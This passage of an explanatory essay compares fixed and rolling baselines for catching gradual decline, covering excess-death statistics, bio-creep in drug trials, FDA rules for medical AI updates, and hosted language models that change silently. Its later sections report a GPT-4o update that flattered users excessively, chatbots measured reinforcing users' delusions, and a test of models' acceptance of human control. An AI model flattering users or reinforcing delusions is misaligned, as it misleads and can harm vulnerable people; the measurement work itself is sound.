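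The guide also criticises charts of twelve-month rolling averages because consecutive points share eleven of their twelve months. A change in the average may only reflect an old month dropping out. In the guide's example of staff sickness, the rolling chart appeared to show a sixth consecutive month of deterioration in September 2017, although the figure for that month alone showed a significant improvement.

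### The five-year average for excess deaths

National statistics offices face the same choice when they estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal conditions. Until 2024 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used the average of five recent years as the expected number, so the figure for 2019 came from 2014 to 2018.

This average lagged even before the pandemic. The UK population was growing and ageing, which tends to raise the number of deaths. ONS's old method gives 23,036 excess deaths in 2016, 24,000 in 2017 and 25,224 in 2018. The rolling gap is 3d when w = 5, so a steady increase of about 8,000 deaths a year would produce an excess of about 24,000 every year without any unusual event. A newer ONS method, which allows for population changes and trends in death rates, gives 941, 2,925 and 522 for the same three years.

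The old method estimated about 84,000 excess deaths in 2020. Including that year in the average would have raised the expected number of deaths and made later excess deaths look smaller, so ONS reused the 2015 to 2019 average for 2021. *Understanding excess deaths during a pandemic* (Caul, 2022) explains that ONS did not want to keep those years indefinitely because the structure of the population was changing. For 2022 it used 2016 to 2019 plus 2021.

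That choice let some pandemic deaths into the baseline, since 2021 had about 62,000 excess deaths by the old method. Caul reported that the new set of years raised the expected number by an average of 213 deaths a week, or 2%, which removes about 11,000 deaths from the excess over a year. ONS had considered subtracting deaths involving COVID-19 from the 2020 and 2021 totals, but many of those people would have died in the same year anyway, so the expected number would have been too low. ONS also told users who preferred a 2015 to 2019 baseline where to find the data. The Press and Journal reported that the average used for 2023 covered 2017 to 2019, 2021 and 2022.

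In February 2024 ONS replaced the average with a statistical model of death rates by age, sex and region. The model uses five years of data ending a year before the month being estimated, so a new epidemic cannot immediately raise the expected number of deaths. ONS also excludes months from that data if COVID-19 was the underlying cause of at least 15% of deaths. The new method cut the estimate of excess deaths in 2023 from 31,442 to 10,994. ONS published old and new estimates side by side for every year from 2011 to 2023, which amounts to a bridge test. The statistician David Spiegelhalter welcomed the change, but told the Science Media Centre that no method of assessing excess deaths is the correct one.

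Unlike the old average, the new model can miss slow drift entirely because it projects the recent trend forward. If death rates rise steadily, it predicts further rises, and the gap between registered and expected deaths shrinks to zero. In a paper for its methods panel, ONS (2024) acknowledged that high mortality gets "baked into the expectation for the next period" and that the model will not flag a gradual worsening of health. For the first 38 weeks of 2024, the model predicted 444,865 deaths in England and Wales, slightly more than the number registered in the same weeks of 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

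The result for 2024, 32,114 fewer deaths than expected, was less strange than this comparison suggests. The age-adjusted death rate was also about as low as in 2019, when the model gave a similar result. The choice of window mattered more in 2023. The UK had 17,932 fewer deaths than expected with a three-year baseline and 11,386 fewer with a four-year one, but 10,994 more with five years, 15,417 more with six and 14,880 more with seven. The ONS describes the choice of five years as essentially arbitrary.

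The same paper considered comparing deaths with the fitted level at the end of the baseline period, a year earlier, instead of projecting the trend. This would show a steady rise as a small positive gap each year but, as a chained comparison, would never show the accumulated change. ONS's age-adjusted death rates for individual years can show it, because anyone can compare 2024 with 2011 directly. Nafilyan (2025), in *Excess deaths*, announced improvements to the model concerning public holidays, age groups and uncertainty, and ONS decided not to pursue a longer baseline.

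Australia kept a fixed reference for longer. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) compared the pandemic years with a baseline of 2013 to 2019, then switched in July 2026 to a rolling seven-year baseline. The main reasons ABS's *Excess mortality methodology* (2026) gives are that the old baseline had become too distant and that COVID-19 was now a persistent cause of death, which any realistic estimate of expected deaths should include. The bureau left out 2022 because that year's peak made later estimates implausibly high. Under the new method, Australia had 3,208 fewer deaths in 2024 than expected.

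The bureau warns against comparing this figure with its earlier ones, so the switch is a series break. The old figures estimated how many more people died than would have died without the pandemic, whereas the new ones measure departures from a baseline that includes COVID-19. A negative number therefore does not mean that mortality has returned to its pre-pandemic path.

### Control charts for hospital AI

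Feng and colleagues propose that hospitals set up units to monitor their AI software with control charts, much as they already do for other aspects of care. Their example is a hypothetical program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Its manufacturer might specify that 95% of predictions should fall within 5 millimetres of mercury of the true value. The unit would chart the prediction errors and investigate when they exceeded what that specification allows.

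Accuracy can drop because the hospital is treating different patients or because new treatment guidelines have changed how a patient's medication history relates to later blood pressure. To tell these causes apart, Feng and colleagues recommend methods that compare the original model with a version refitted to recent data. These methods respond only when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Hospitals can also chart the inputs alone, so they don't have to wait for outcomes that may take years to appear.

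Medical AI is also harder to monitor because doctors act on its predictions. If a warning of low blood pressure leads them to give treatment that prevents the drop, the correct warning can look like a false alarm in the data. Feng and colleagues describe a proposal and do not report results from a hospital that has tried it.

Later work on medical AI has kept the idea of a fixed reference. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, define degradation as a fall below the model's score on its original validation data by more than a set margin:

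m(f; Dₜ) < m(f; D_val) − δ

Here m is a performance measure such as accuracy, f is the model, Dₜ is the current data, D_val is the validation data and δ is the margin. Because the validation score stays fixed, the gap between it and the current score widens as losses accumulate. But the test is applied to each period separately, as in a Shewhart chart, so it will miss a small lasting loss within the margin, which a CUSUM of the same gap could detect.

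Whether a chart shows drift also depends on the measure it tracks. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. A hospital that charted only how well the models ranked patients would have missed this drift.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a working group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. The group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients. In one case, a software update to mammography equipment tripled the share of women recalled for further tests, although the AI that read the scans had not changed. Either a fixed or a rolling baseline would reveal a jump like that. The group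 also mentions light boxes for eye tests, whose bulbs dim over time and change patients' measured eyesight. This change might never stand out against last year's average but would show against a fixed reference, although the clinic would still have to find out that the bulbs were the cause.

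## Medical software updates compared with the last approved version

A control chart can show that a hospital's software has become less accurate, but the manufacturer's updates can also make it less accurate, so someone has to decide whether each new version may replace the old one. The obvious test is to compare the new version with the one in use. Drug researchers have worried since at least 2003 that a series of such comparisons can let quality slip, a problem they call bio-creep.

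### Non-inferiority trials and bio-creep

Bio-creep arises from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Researchers run these trials when a good treatment already exists, because giving patients a placebo would be unethical and further improvement may not be possible. The new treatment may still be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take. The margin is the loss of efficacy that researchers will accept in return for those benefits, as Mo, Lim and colleagues explain in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020).

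Suppose the standard drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. A trial finds that the new drug's cure rate is 3 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 points lower to 1 point higher. The new drug passes because the whole interval lies within the margin. A smaller trial might produce the same estimate with an interval from 12 points lower to 6 points higher, and the drug would fail because the data could not rule out a loss of more than 10 points.

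The drug that passed is probably a little worse than the old one. If it becomes the new standard, the next drug has to come within 10 points of 77% rather than 80%. After four generations, each 3 points worse than the last, the cure rate is 68%. The total loss then exceeds the margin, as it did with the twelve chatbot releases.

Trials add to the problem when patients assigned to one drug take the other, because this makes the two groups more alike. If the new drug cures 10 percentage points fewer patients and 30% of each group switch, the measured gap shrinks to 4 points. According to Mo and colleagues, even 10% switching can raise the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. They also considered four successive trials of drugs that were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. With 30% of patients switching, the last of these drugs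 had a 7% chance of becoming the new standard.

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how often treatments worse than the standard pass non-inferiority trials. They simulated each of 174 trials 10,000 times, using its own margin and sample size. If 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse than the standard, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse. The result depends heavily on the assumed 69%, and a treatment counts as worse however small the difference. The simulations cover single trials, so they do not show that treatment in any field of medicine has deteriorated.

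The margins were often generous. In trials that counted successes and failures, the standard treatment worked for 82% of patients on average, and the median margin was 10 percentage points. With those figures, a new treatment could fail in 28% of patients instead of 18% and still count as no worse.

A fixed reference can limit the total loss. *A victim of its own progress*, a review of migraine trials, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the trials that compared the older drug with a placebo. But *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that a drug's advantage over placebo may be smaller today than when researchers last measured it. The European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group in new trials where possible, but *Through the looking glass* points out that this is often unethical when an effective treatment exists.

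### Three rules for approving a stream of updates

A software company can propose an update every month, so losses could build up much faster than with drugs. Until 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which do not change after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers make updates under a procedure agreed in advance, but did not specify how the procedure should evaluate them. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) designed several such procedures and tested them in simulations.

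In their framework, the manufacturer proposes a new model at each time step and may change it in any way, including for the worse. The procedure tests the model on newly collected patient data, and if the model passes within a set number of steps, it replaces the one in use. The simulated models classify patients as sick or healthy. Their quality is measured by sensitivity, the share of sick patients they identify, and specificity, the share of healthy patients they clear.

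An update is acceptable compared with an older model if

m(new) ≥ m(old) − ε for both measures, and

m(new) > m(old) for at least one of them,

where m is the value of a measure and ε is the non-inferiority margin, 0.05 in the simulations. These conditions let a manufacturer give up a little specificity for better sensitivity, which may be a good trade.

But a series of such trades can leave the model worse on both measures. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125, and the next lowers specificity by 0.025 and raises sensitivity by 0.0125. Each update is acceptable when compared with the previous version, but after both, sensitivity and specificity are each 0.0125 lower than at the start. Data from more patients would not prevent this, because the decline does not come from measurement error.

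The choice of comparator therefore matters. The initial-model rule requires an update to be acceptable compared with the first approved model. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that a manufacturer might defend this rule by pointing out that the law only requires software to improve on care without it. The last-approved rule compares the update with the model now in use, which encourages improvement over time. The all-approved rule requires the update to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far.

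The table shows the average results of 50 runs of two simulations.

| Rule | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Gradual decline: updates approved | Alternating: final sensitivity | Alternating: updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 | 0 |
| Initial-model | 0.779 | 1.2 | 0.749 | 42.4 |
| Last-approved | 0.715 | 8.9 | 0.801 | 2.7 |
| All-approved | 0.778 | 1.0 | 0.799 | 1.9 |

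### Gradual decline

The first simulation ran for 200 steps and used the trades just described, in which each proposal lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other. A manufacturer could submit such updates in good faith. It might want a cheaper model that needs fewer blood tests, or it might train on data that do not represent future patients.

Under the last-approved rule, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. Both losses exceed the margin of 0.05, even though only about nine updates were approved. In a group of 1,000 sick patients, the final model would miss 285 instead of 212.

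The other two rules nearly stopped the decline. After one approved trade, the next proposal is worse than the initial model on both measures, so it fails both rules' requirement to be better on at least one. Sensitivity ended at 0.779 under the initial-model rule and 0.778 under the all-approved rule.

### When the initial model becomes too weak a comparator

The initial-model rule did much worse in the second simulation. The proposed models improved for the first 15 of 100 steps, then alternated between ten-step stretches of decline and improvement. Sensitivity started at 0.697 and ended at 0.749 under the initial-model rule, compared with 0.801 under the last-approved rule and 0.799 under the all-approved rule.

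By the time the proposed models began to get worse, the initial model was much less sensitive than the one in use. Going from a sensitivity of 0.80 to 0.75 is a clear loss, but 0.75 is still higher than the initial model's 0.697. The initial-model rule therefore approved about 42 updates, and performance rose and fell with the proposals. Sensitivity averaged 0.766 over the whole simulation, hardly better than the 0.762 from approving everything. The NHS dice example had the same flaw, because limits set before the better treatment hid the later drop.

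The last-approved rule worked well here because sensitivity and specificity fell together, so a declining update was no better than the current model on either measure and usually failed. A manufacturer could use this rule fairly safely if it knew that each update would either improve both measures or worsen both, but few manufacturers could know that in advance.

The all-approved rule avoided both failures. If the tests make no errors, it keeps each measure within ε of the highest value that any approved model has reached:

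m(new) ≥ (highest m among approved models) − ε

This limit stays the same no matter how many updates follow, whereas with a single reference, the permitted loss grows each time an operator replaces it. The comparator also becomes harder to match as the software improves.

### Limiting errors over many tests

Repeated testing gives bad updates many chances to pass by luck. If a manufacturer proposes 40 bad updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, two will pass on average. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore limited the expected number of bad approvals under the all-approved rule to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. They count an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with at least one previously approved model.

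Each proposal uses part of this budget until its tests drop out of the window. If 15 proposals share the budget equally, each may have at most about a 1.3% chance of wrongly passing, instead of 5%.

Adding comparators does not use up more of the budget, because the tests follow a fixed order. A candidate is compared with the oldest approved model first and must pass each comparison before moving to the next. A bad update is unacceptable compared with at least one of these models, so it can win approval only by passing that comparison by mistake. The chance of this is at most the proposal's share of the budget, and adding up the shares gives the limit for the whole window.

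Errors can still accumulate over longer periods, with up to about two bad approvals expected in 150 steps. An endless window would prevent this, but the budget would run down until the procedure approved almost nothing. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that human experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### The cost of slower approval

Stricter tests also delay good updates. In another simulation, the manufacturer retrained its model on a growing set of patient data for 40 steps. Sensitivity rose from 0.574 to more than 0.95 under every rule that allowed updates, but it rose more slowly under the stricter rules. Average sensitivity over the period was 0.922 when every update went through at once, 0.840 under the last-approved rule and 0.825 under the all-approved rule. If the same number of sick patients arrived at each step, the models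 in use under the all-approved rule would miss about 97 more of every 1,000 than those used under immediate approval.

Most of that loss in sensitivity comes from waiting for statistical proof, since the last-approved rule was almost as slow as the all-approved rule. The all-approved rule's extra comparators and tighter error budget lowered average sensitivity by another 0.015. The gap was similar in a 20-step simulation where each proposal was 4% better than the model in use, with averages of 0.771 under the last-approved rule and 0.753 under the all-approved rule.

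Feng, Emerson and Simon also tried a variant that recovers some of its error budget when a new model is shown to be better than the previous benchmark. This variant raised the average in the 20-step simulation only slightly, to 0.757. They write that its final models differed from those of the last-approved rule by 4%, but their results table shows almost no difference.

### When the ranking of models changes

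All these results assume that the patients stay the same. When the simulated population changed, the all-approved rule still controlled errors if the models kept their ranking, but failed if the ranking changed. Suppose one model is better at recognising pneumonia in winter and another in summer. A test on winter data will favour the winter model, which will then perform worse than the summer model for the next six months.

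Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated this with models whose performance rose and fell in cycles. Each proposed model was worse than the current one on average, but better at certain times. After 100 steps, sensitivity was 0.633 under the all-approved rule and 0.773 with no updates. These final figures exaggerate the harm because they were measured at one point in the cycle, but average sensitivity was also lower under the rule, at 0.687 compared with 0.712. Comparing each update with more old models does not help if all the comparisons use data from an unrepresentative period. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using their method.

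Feng and colleagues, who proposed the hospital monitoring units, warn that a guarantee for one measure may not protect others, and that a guarantee for patients on average does not protect every subgroup. They found very few studies of continual monitoring and updating on medical data, and most of those used simulated data or a single private dataset.

### Hip implants and clearance by resemblance

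For physical devices, US regulators have long accepted a chained comparison that requires much less evidence than a non-inferiority trial. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a device after showing "substantial equivalence" to an earlier one, its predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, in a chain that can go back to devices sold before the device law of 1976.

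In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the predecessors of one metal-on-metal hip implant and found 95 different devices. The FDA had cleared a well-known implant of this type, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that many predicates were never assessed for safety and effectiveness, so clearance means only that the FDA considers a device no less safe and effective than its predicate. The summary for a Biomet hip system that the FDA cleared in December 2004 read "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing.

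Metal-on-metal hips often needed repeat surgery, at a rate at least four times that of traditional hip replacements, according to *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (University of California, San Francisco, 2013). They could also release chromium ions into the blood. A device that its maker had voluntarily recalled could still serve as a predicate unless the FDA had ordered its removal or a court had ruled against it.

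This case differs from bio-creep in drug trials, where researchers at least measure how patients fare. The 95 devices also may not have formed a single line, because a manufacturer could claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices. The high failure rate therefore can't be read as the sum of many small losses. A trial against traditional hip replacements, an established fixed reference, could have revealed the problem before the implants went on sale, but the FDA did not require one.

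### Current FDA rules for AI updates

In December 2022, Congress broke part of this chain for planned updates. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. But a manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device using such a device as the predicate must use the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan.

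The FDA explains how to write such a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024); the current version dates from August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding. The 2024 text recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes, with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand. If an update fails the criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the update. The number of authorised plans rose markedly in 2024, particularly for heart and radiology devices, according to Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*.

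The FDA recommends comparing each modified version with both the original device and the last modified version. This combines a fixed reference with a chained comparison, and would catch both the gradual decline and the sudden losses in the simulations. But it could miss a slow decline after an improvement. Suppose the original scores 0.70, updates raise the score to 0.80, and every later update lowers it by 0.02. With a margin of 0.05 for both comparisons, the score could fall to 0.66 before an update failed. Comparing each update with every approved version would stop the fall at 0.76.

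Manufacturers could close this gap within the FDA's guidance. In an appendix, the FDA asks how they will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version", which could include the best-performing one. It also asks them to assess the cumulative effect of all planned changes. But it does not set a common margin, so the protection depends on the criteria in each plan.

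The reference can also move when the manufacturer applies for a new clearance. Once the FDA clears a device that includes the planned changes, that device can become a predicate. During that review, the FDA wants to understand the device's current performance but does not intend to reassess whether changes made under the plan were adequate. The law therefore prevents a planned update from becoming a predicate on its own, but allows each newly cleared device to serve as the predicate for the next.

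The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance once an update is in use. The appendix has questions about how they will track adverse events for each update, detect changes in patient subgroups and respond if an update causes more harm than earlier versions. Another question is whether they have a plan for returning to a previous version. But a manufacturer without a risk-based plan for monitoring real-world performance may explain why it does not need one. The law allows the FDA to set performance requirements for planned changes and to require notification if the device stops working as intended.

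When outcomes are slow to appear, Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for software that predicts 30-day survival. They also argue that an independent body should do the monitoring, because a manufacturer that checks its own product has a conflict of interest. They propose that the regulator should be able to suspend the software's licence if several hospitals find a substantial decline.

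Hospitals can investigate a decline more easily if they know when the software changed. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling disclose the change control plan, describe the updates made so far and report current performance. It also asks manufacturers how they will show users which version produced a result, and whether users can read about an update before installing it or refuse it.

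## Hosted language models that change under the same name

The FDA asks makers of medical software to show which version produced a result, but customers of a hosted language model often cannot tell. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and customers send it requests through an application programming interface (API), specifying a model name such as gpt-4.1. The provider can change the system behind that name, so the model a customer tested in January may not be the one that responds in June, even if the customer has changed nothing.

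### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to this problem in 2023 by giving the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li cite this result in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) as evidence that hosted models can fail without warning.

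Critics objected to how the researchers had scored some tasks. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the raw text from running even when the code inside was correct. In another test, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers appeared to collapse, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that couldn't tell prime numbers from composite ones would have scored 100% if it called every number prime and zero if it called every number composite. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test, and accuracy still fell between the two versions, from 84% to 51%.

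GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but the first scores were poor evidence that its abilities had declined. Still, the formatting marks were a failure for a company whose software ran the model's code automatically. Whether a change counts as a loss depends partly on what the customer uses the model for.

### A change in serving and a change of model

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini distinguishes two ways a hosted model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the name but changes how it delivers it, for example by adding a safety filter or changing a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name or removes it.

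In August 2025, three bugs degraded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a case of version drift. According to Chishti and colleagues, routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another bug inserted stray characters into answers. In July 2026, Anthropic changed its service deliberately when it brought back its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, an example of product drift. Google announced the switch in a changelog but not in the answers.

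Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's documentation says that gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this can make. They used 14 opening messages, including some that suggested mania or a belief in conspiracies, and had another language model play the user for 20 turns. GPT-5 then graded the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

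In mid-August 2025, a hosted OpenAI model's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by about ten to one. In early October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones in the model offered under the same name. The August results came from an earlier benchmark, so a difference in procedure might have caused the reversal. But GPT-4o's scores hardly changed between the same two dates, which makes that explanation less likely. The comparison rests on only 14 conversations per date, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company replaced the model or changed how the model was served.

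Customers can reduce this problem by requesting a dated version, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but a dated version's behaviour can still change. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that its dated versions stay the same, but its promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

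Testing through the API also may not show what ordinary users get. In the October tests, human graders gave GPT-4o an average score of 12.7 for harmful behaviour through the API but 7.4 on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI had described the API version as a way to evaluate the ChatGPT model, but the website can add its own instructions and filters. A regulator who compared last year's API score with this year's website score could mistake a difference between the API and the website for a change in the model.

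Chishti and colleagues suggest that customers write down what they need from a model and block any update that doesn't meet those requirements. A company might require 95% of generated database code to pass its tests and all structured output to be in the right format. These thresholds are fixed references, but a company can only block an update if it controls when to switch. If the provider changes the model silently, the same tests can at best reveal the problem afterwards.

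Small tests can also raise false alarms. In one trial with 25 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a silent change in infrastructure, but they also found that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could explain the failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's tests did not flag its best-known problem with an update. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, without changing the name. Kirgis and colleagues recount that users complained the chatbot now flattered them excessively, that some found it unusable, and that OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week.

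In a follow-up post that May, OpenAI said that its pre-launch evaluations had generally looked good. Users had also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, and decided to launch based on the other results. OpenAI also said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

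An A/B test is a chained comparison, but an older reference alone would not have solved the problem here. People often like being flattered, so the update could still have looked like an improvement if OpenAI had compared its approval ratings with those of the first GPT-4o. OpenAI needed to measure flattery directly. Even a comparison with the previous version might then have caught so large a change, and a fixed reference would have been needed mainly to catch a slower one.

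The episode also makes later models look good by comparison, because GPT-4o was notorious for flattery. On the ChatGPT website in October 2025, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 1.66 per turn and GPT-5 had 0.78. GPT-5 flattered users about half as much, but Kirgis and colleagues still recorded nearly one instance per turn, and more flattery than pushback. The exact scores are uncertain because the two human graders agreed only weakly on which replies were sycophantic (a correlation of 0.21).

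### One audit, repeated over 13 months

Facchini tested how long an audit's results stay true. New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias, and an audit can serve as evidence for up to a year. In Facchini's audit, each model played a venture capitalist who read a short pitch for a language-learning app and decided whether to invest, and how much.

The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. The names suggested different genders and origins. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). The combinations produced 216 founders. Each model judged each founder 25 times, which took 5,400 requests per run. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and added five other business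 ideas in the last round. The total was 248,400 requests.

Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across models from five providers. In the last round, this premium was clearly present in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair, since investors might have economic reasons to favour such founders. The audit concerns whether a measurement of the premium remains accurate.

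Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. The table shows what happened to each model and how much more, on average, founders from elite universities received. Founders the model rejected count as receiving zero.

| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Elite premium, September 2025 | Successor's premium, September 2026 |
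|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | The hosting company Together AI withdrew it from its standard service on 14 May 2026 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

GPT-4.1 changed less than most of these replacements. Its premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. In September 2025 it also gave founders with French names noticeably more than those with White American names, but a year later that difference had disappeared. Both tests used exactly the same prompts.

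The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is reasonably good, but it does not show exactly which bias changed. Facchini measured nine effects of name and university, and together they shifted more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The fall in the elite premium was significant when Facchini counted each answer as a separate observation, but no single effect changed significantly in a stricter test that allowed for differences between the 36 founder names. A further run five weeks after the second gave a premium of 0.38, almost the same as before, which suggests GPT-4.1's answers do not normally vary much. The 2025 data do not record which model actually answered, so even if the change is real, its cause is unknown.

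Two other models were less steady over those five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although its name and the version reported with each answer stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had moved almost as much within a single run. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not say how much of these changes was ordinary variation. Before attributing a change over a year to the provider, an auditor needs to know how much the model's results vary from week to week.

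### When a bias changes form

An old audit can also lead people to look for a bias in the wrong place. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave the elite founders it funded €30,435 more than the others it funded. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but gave the ones it funded only €9,403 more. A regulator who tracked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds, even though the total premium for elite founders had more than doubled.

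Mistral's models show a different difficulty. Facchini mainly reports the premium as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread of the results:

d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

Measured in standard deviations, the premium was about 24,084 / 106,000 = 0.23 for the old model and 19,691 / 39,000 = 0.51 for the new one. It more than doubled on this measure while falling in euros, because the new model gave most founders similar sums, which made the standard deviation smaller. The standard deviation is recalculated from each new set of data, so it works like a rolling baseline. Dividing both premiums by the 2025 standard deviation would have shown a small decrease.

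Facchini concludes that the bias belongs to a whole class of models, but that the evidence from an audit applies to one model on one date. The first claim is well supported for the direction of the elite premium, but it would be riskier to apply it to the size of the premium or to biases that Facchini did not test. Facchini also developed this theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can illustrate it but cannot test it independently.

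### How much successive open models differ

Generations of open models are easier to compare because anyone can download the weights and run an old version again. Fan and colleagues tested three generations each of Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Yi. From one generation to the next, scores on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points.

To judge how much of this was noise, they simulated models whose true scores never changed. Those scores still moved by 2.2 points on average, because each test had only 200 questions. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a model answers 55% of questions correctly, the standard error on 200 questions is

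√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 3.5 points.

Fan and colleagues averaged three wordings of each prompt, which would reduce the standard error to 3.5 / √3 = 2.0 points if the three results were independent. The difference between two such averages would then have a standard error of 2.0 × √2 = 2.9 points, and its average absolute value would be about 0.8 times that, or 2.3 points.

However, the three wordings used the same questions, so their errors were probably not independent. In the worst case, averaging would not reduce the noise at all, and the expected change would be about 4 points, still only half of what Fan and colleagues observed. The average change also stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when they left out any one test or any one line of models, so it does not depend on a single odd result.

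In three of the eight steps between generations, the model counted as newer was also larger, and in one of these, from Yi-1.5-6B to Yi-1.5-9B, both models came out at the same time. Fan and colleagues found a similar average change when they kept only steps between models of equal size.

The study's tests and models limit how far the result applies. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed every model to save memory. They altered four of the five tests and used simple rules to derive the correct answers for two of those four. They also cut off every answer at 64 tokens (short pieces of text), although one of the three prompt wordings asked for a reasoned answer, so some models may have run out of space. The 8-point average is therefore weak evidence of how much a large commercial model changes between releases, but it does show that one model's safety score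 may not hold for the next model in the same line.

### Measuring changes in disposition

Anyone who reports that a model has changed needs to know how much the result would vary if it had not. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, builds a test around this question. The test covers three dispositions, Kaplan's term for a model's stable tendencies: turning down unnecessary power and resources, accepting human control, and refusing harmful requests. It uses 30 questions in six wordings for each of the first two and 35 single questions for the third. Another language model classifies the answers.

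In the false-alarm check, which Kaplan calls a null test, each model answers every question twice. The model hasn't changed, so any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. On the questions about power and resources, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan repeated the check on 40 versions and settings of the models. A 95% confidence interval should wrongly indicate a change in about 5% of cases, or 2 of the 40, and it did so in 2. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had also measured how often a model's answer changed when they asked again, reporting rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

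Kaplan then calculates the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms at 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detection. For the steadiest model, the smallest detectable change is about 3 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, because most of the noise comes from the tested models.

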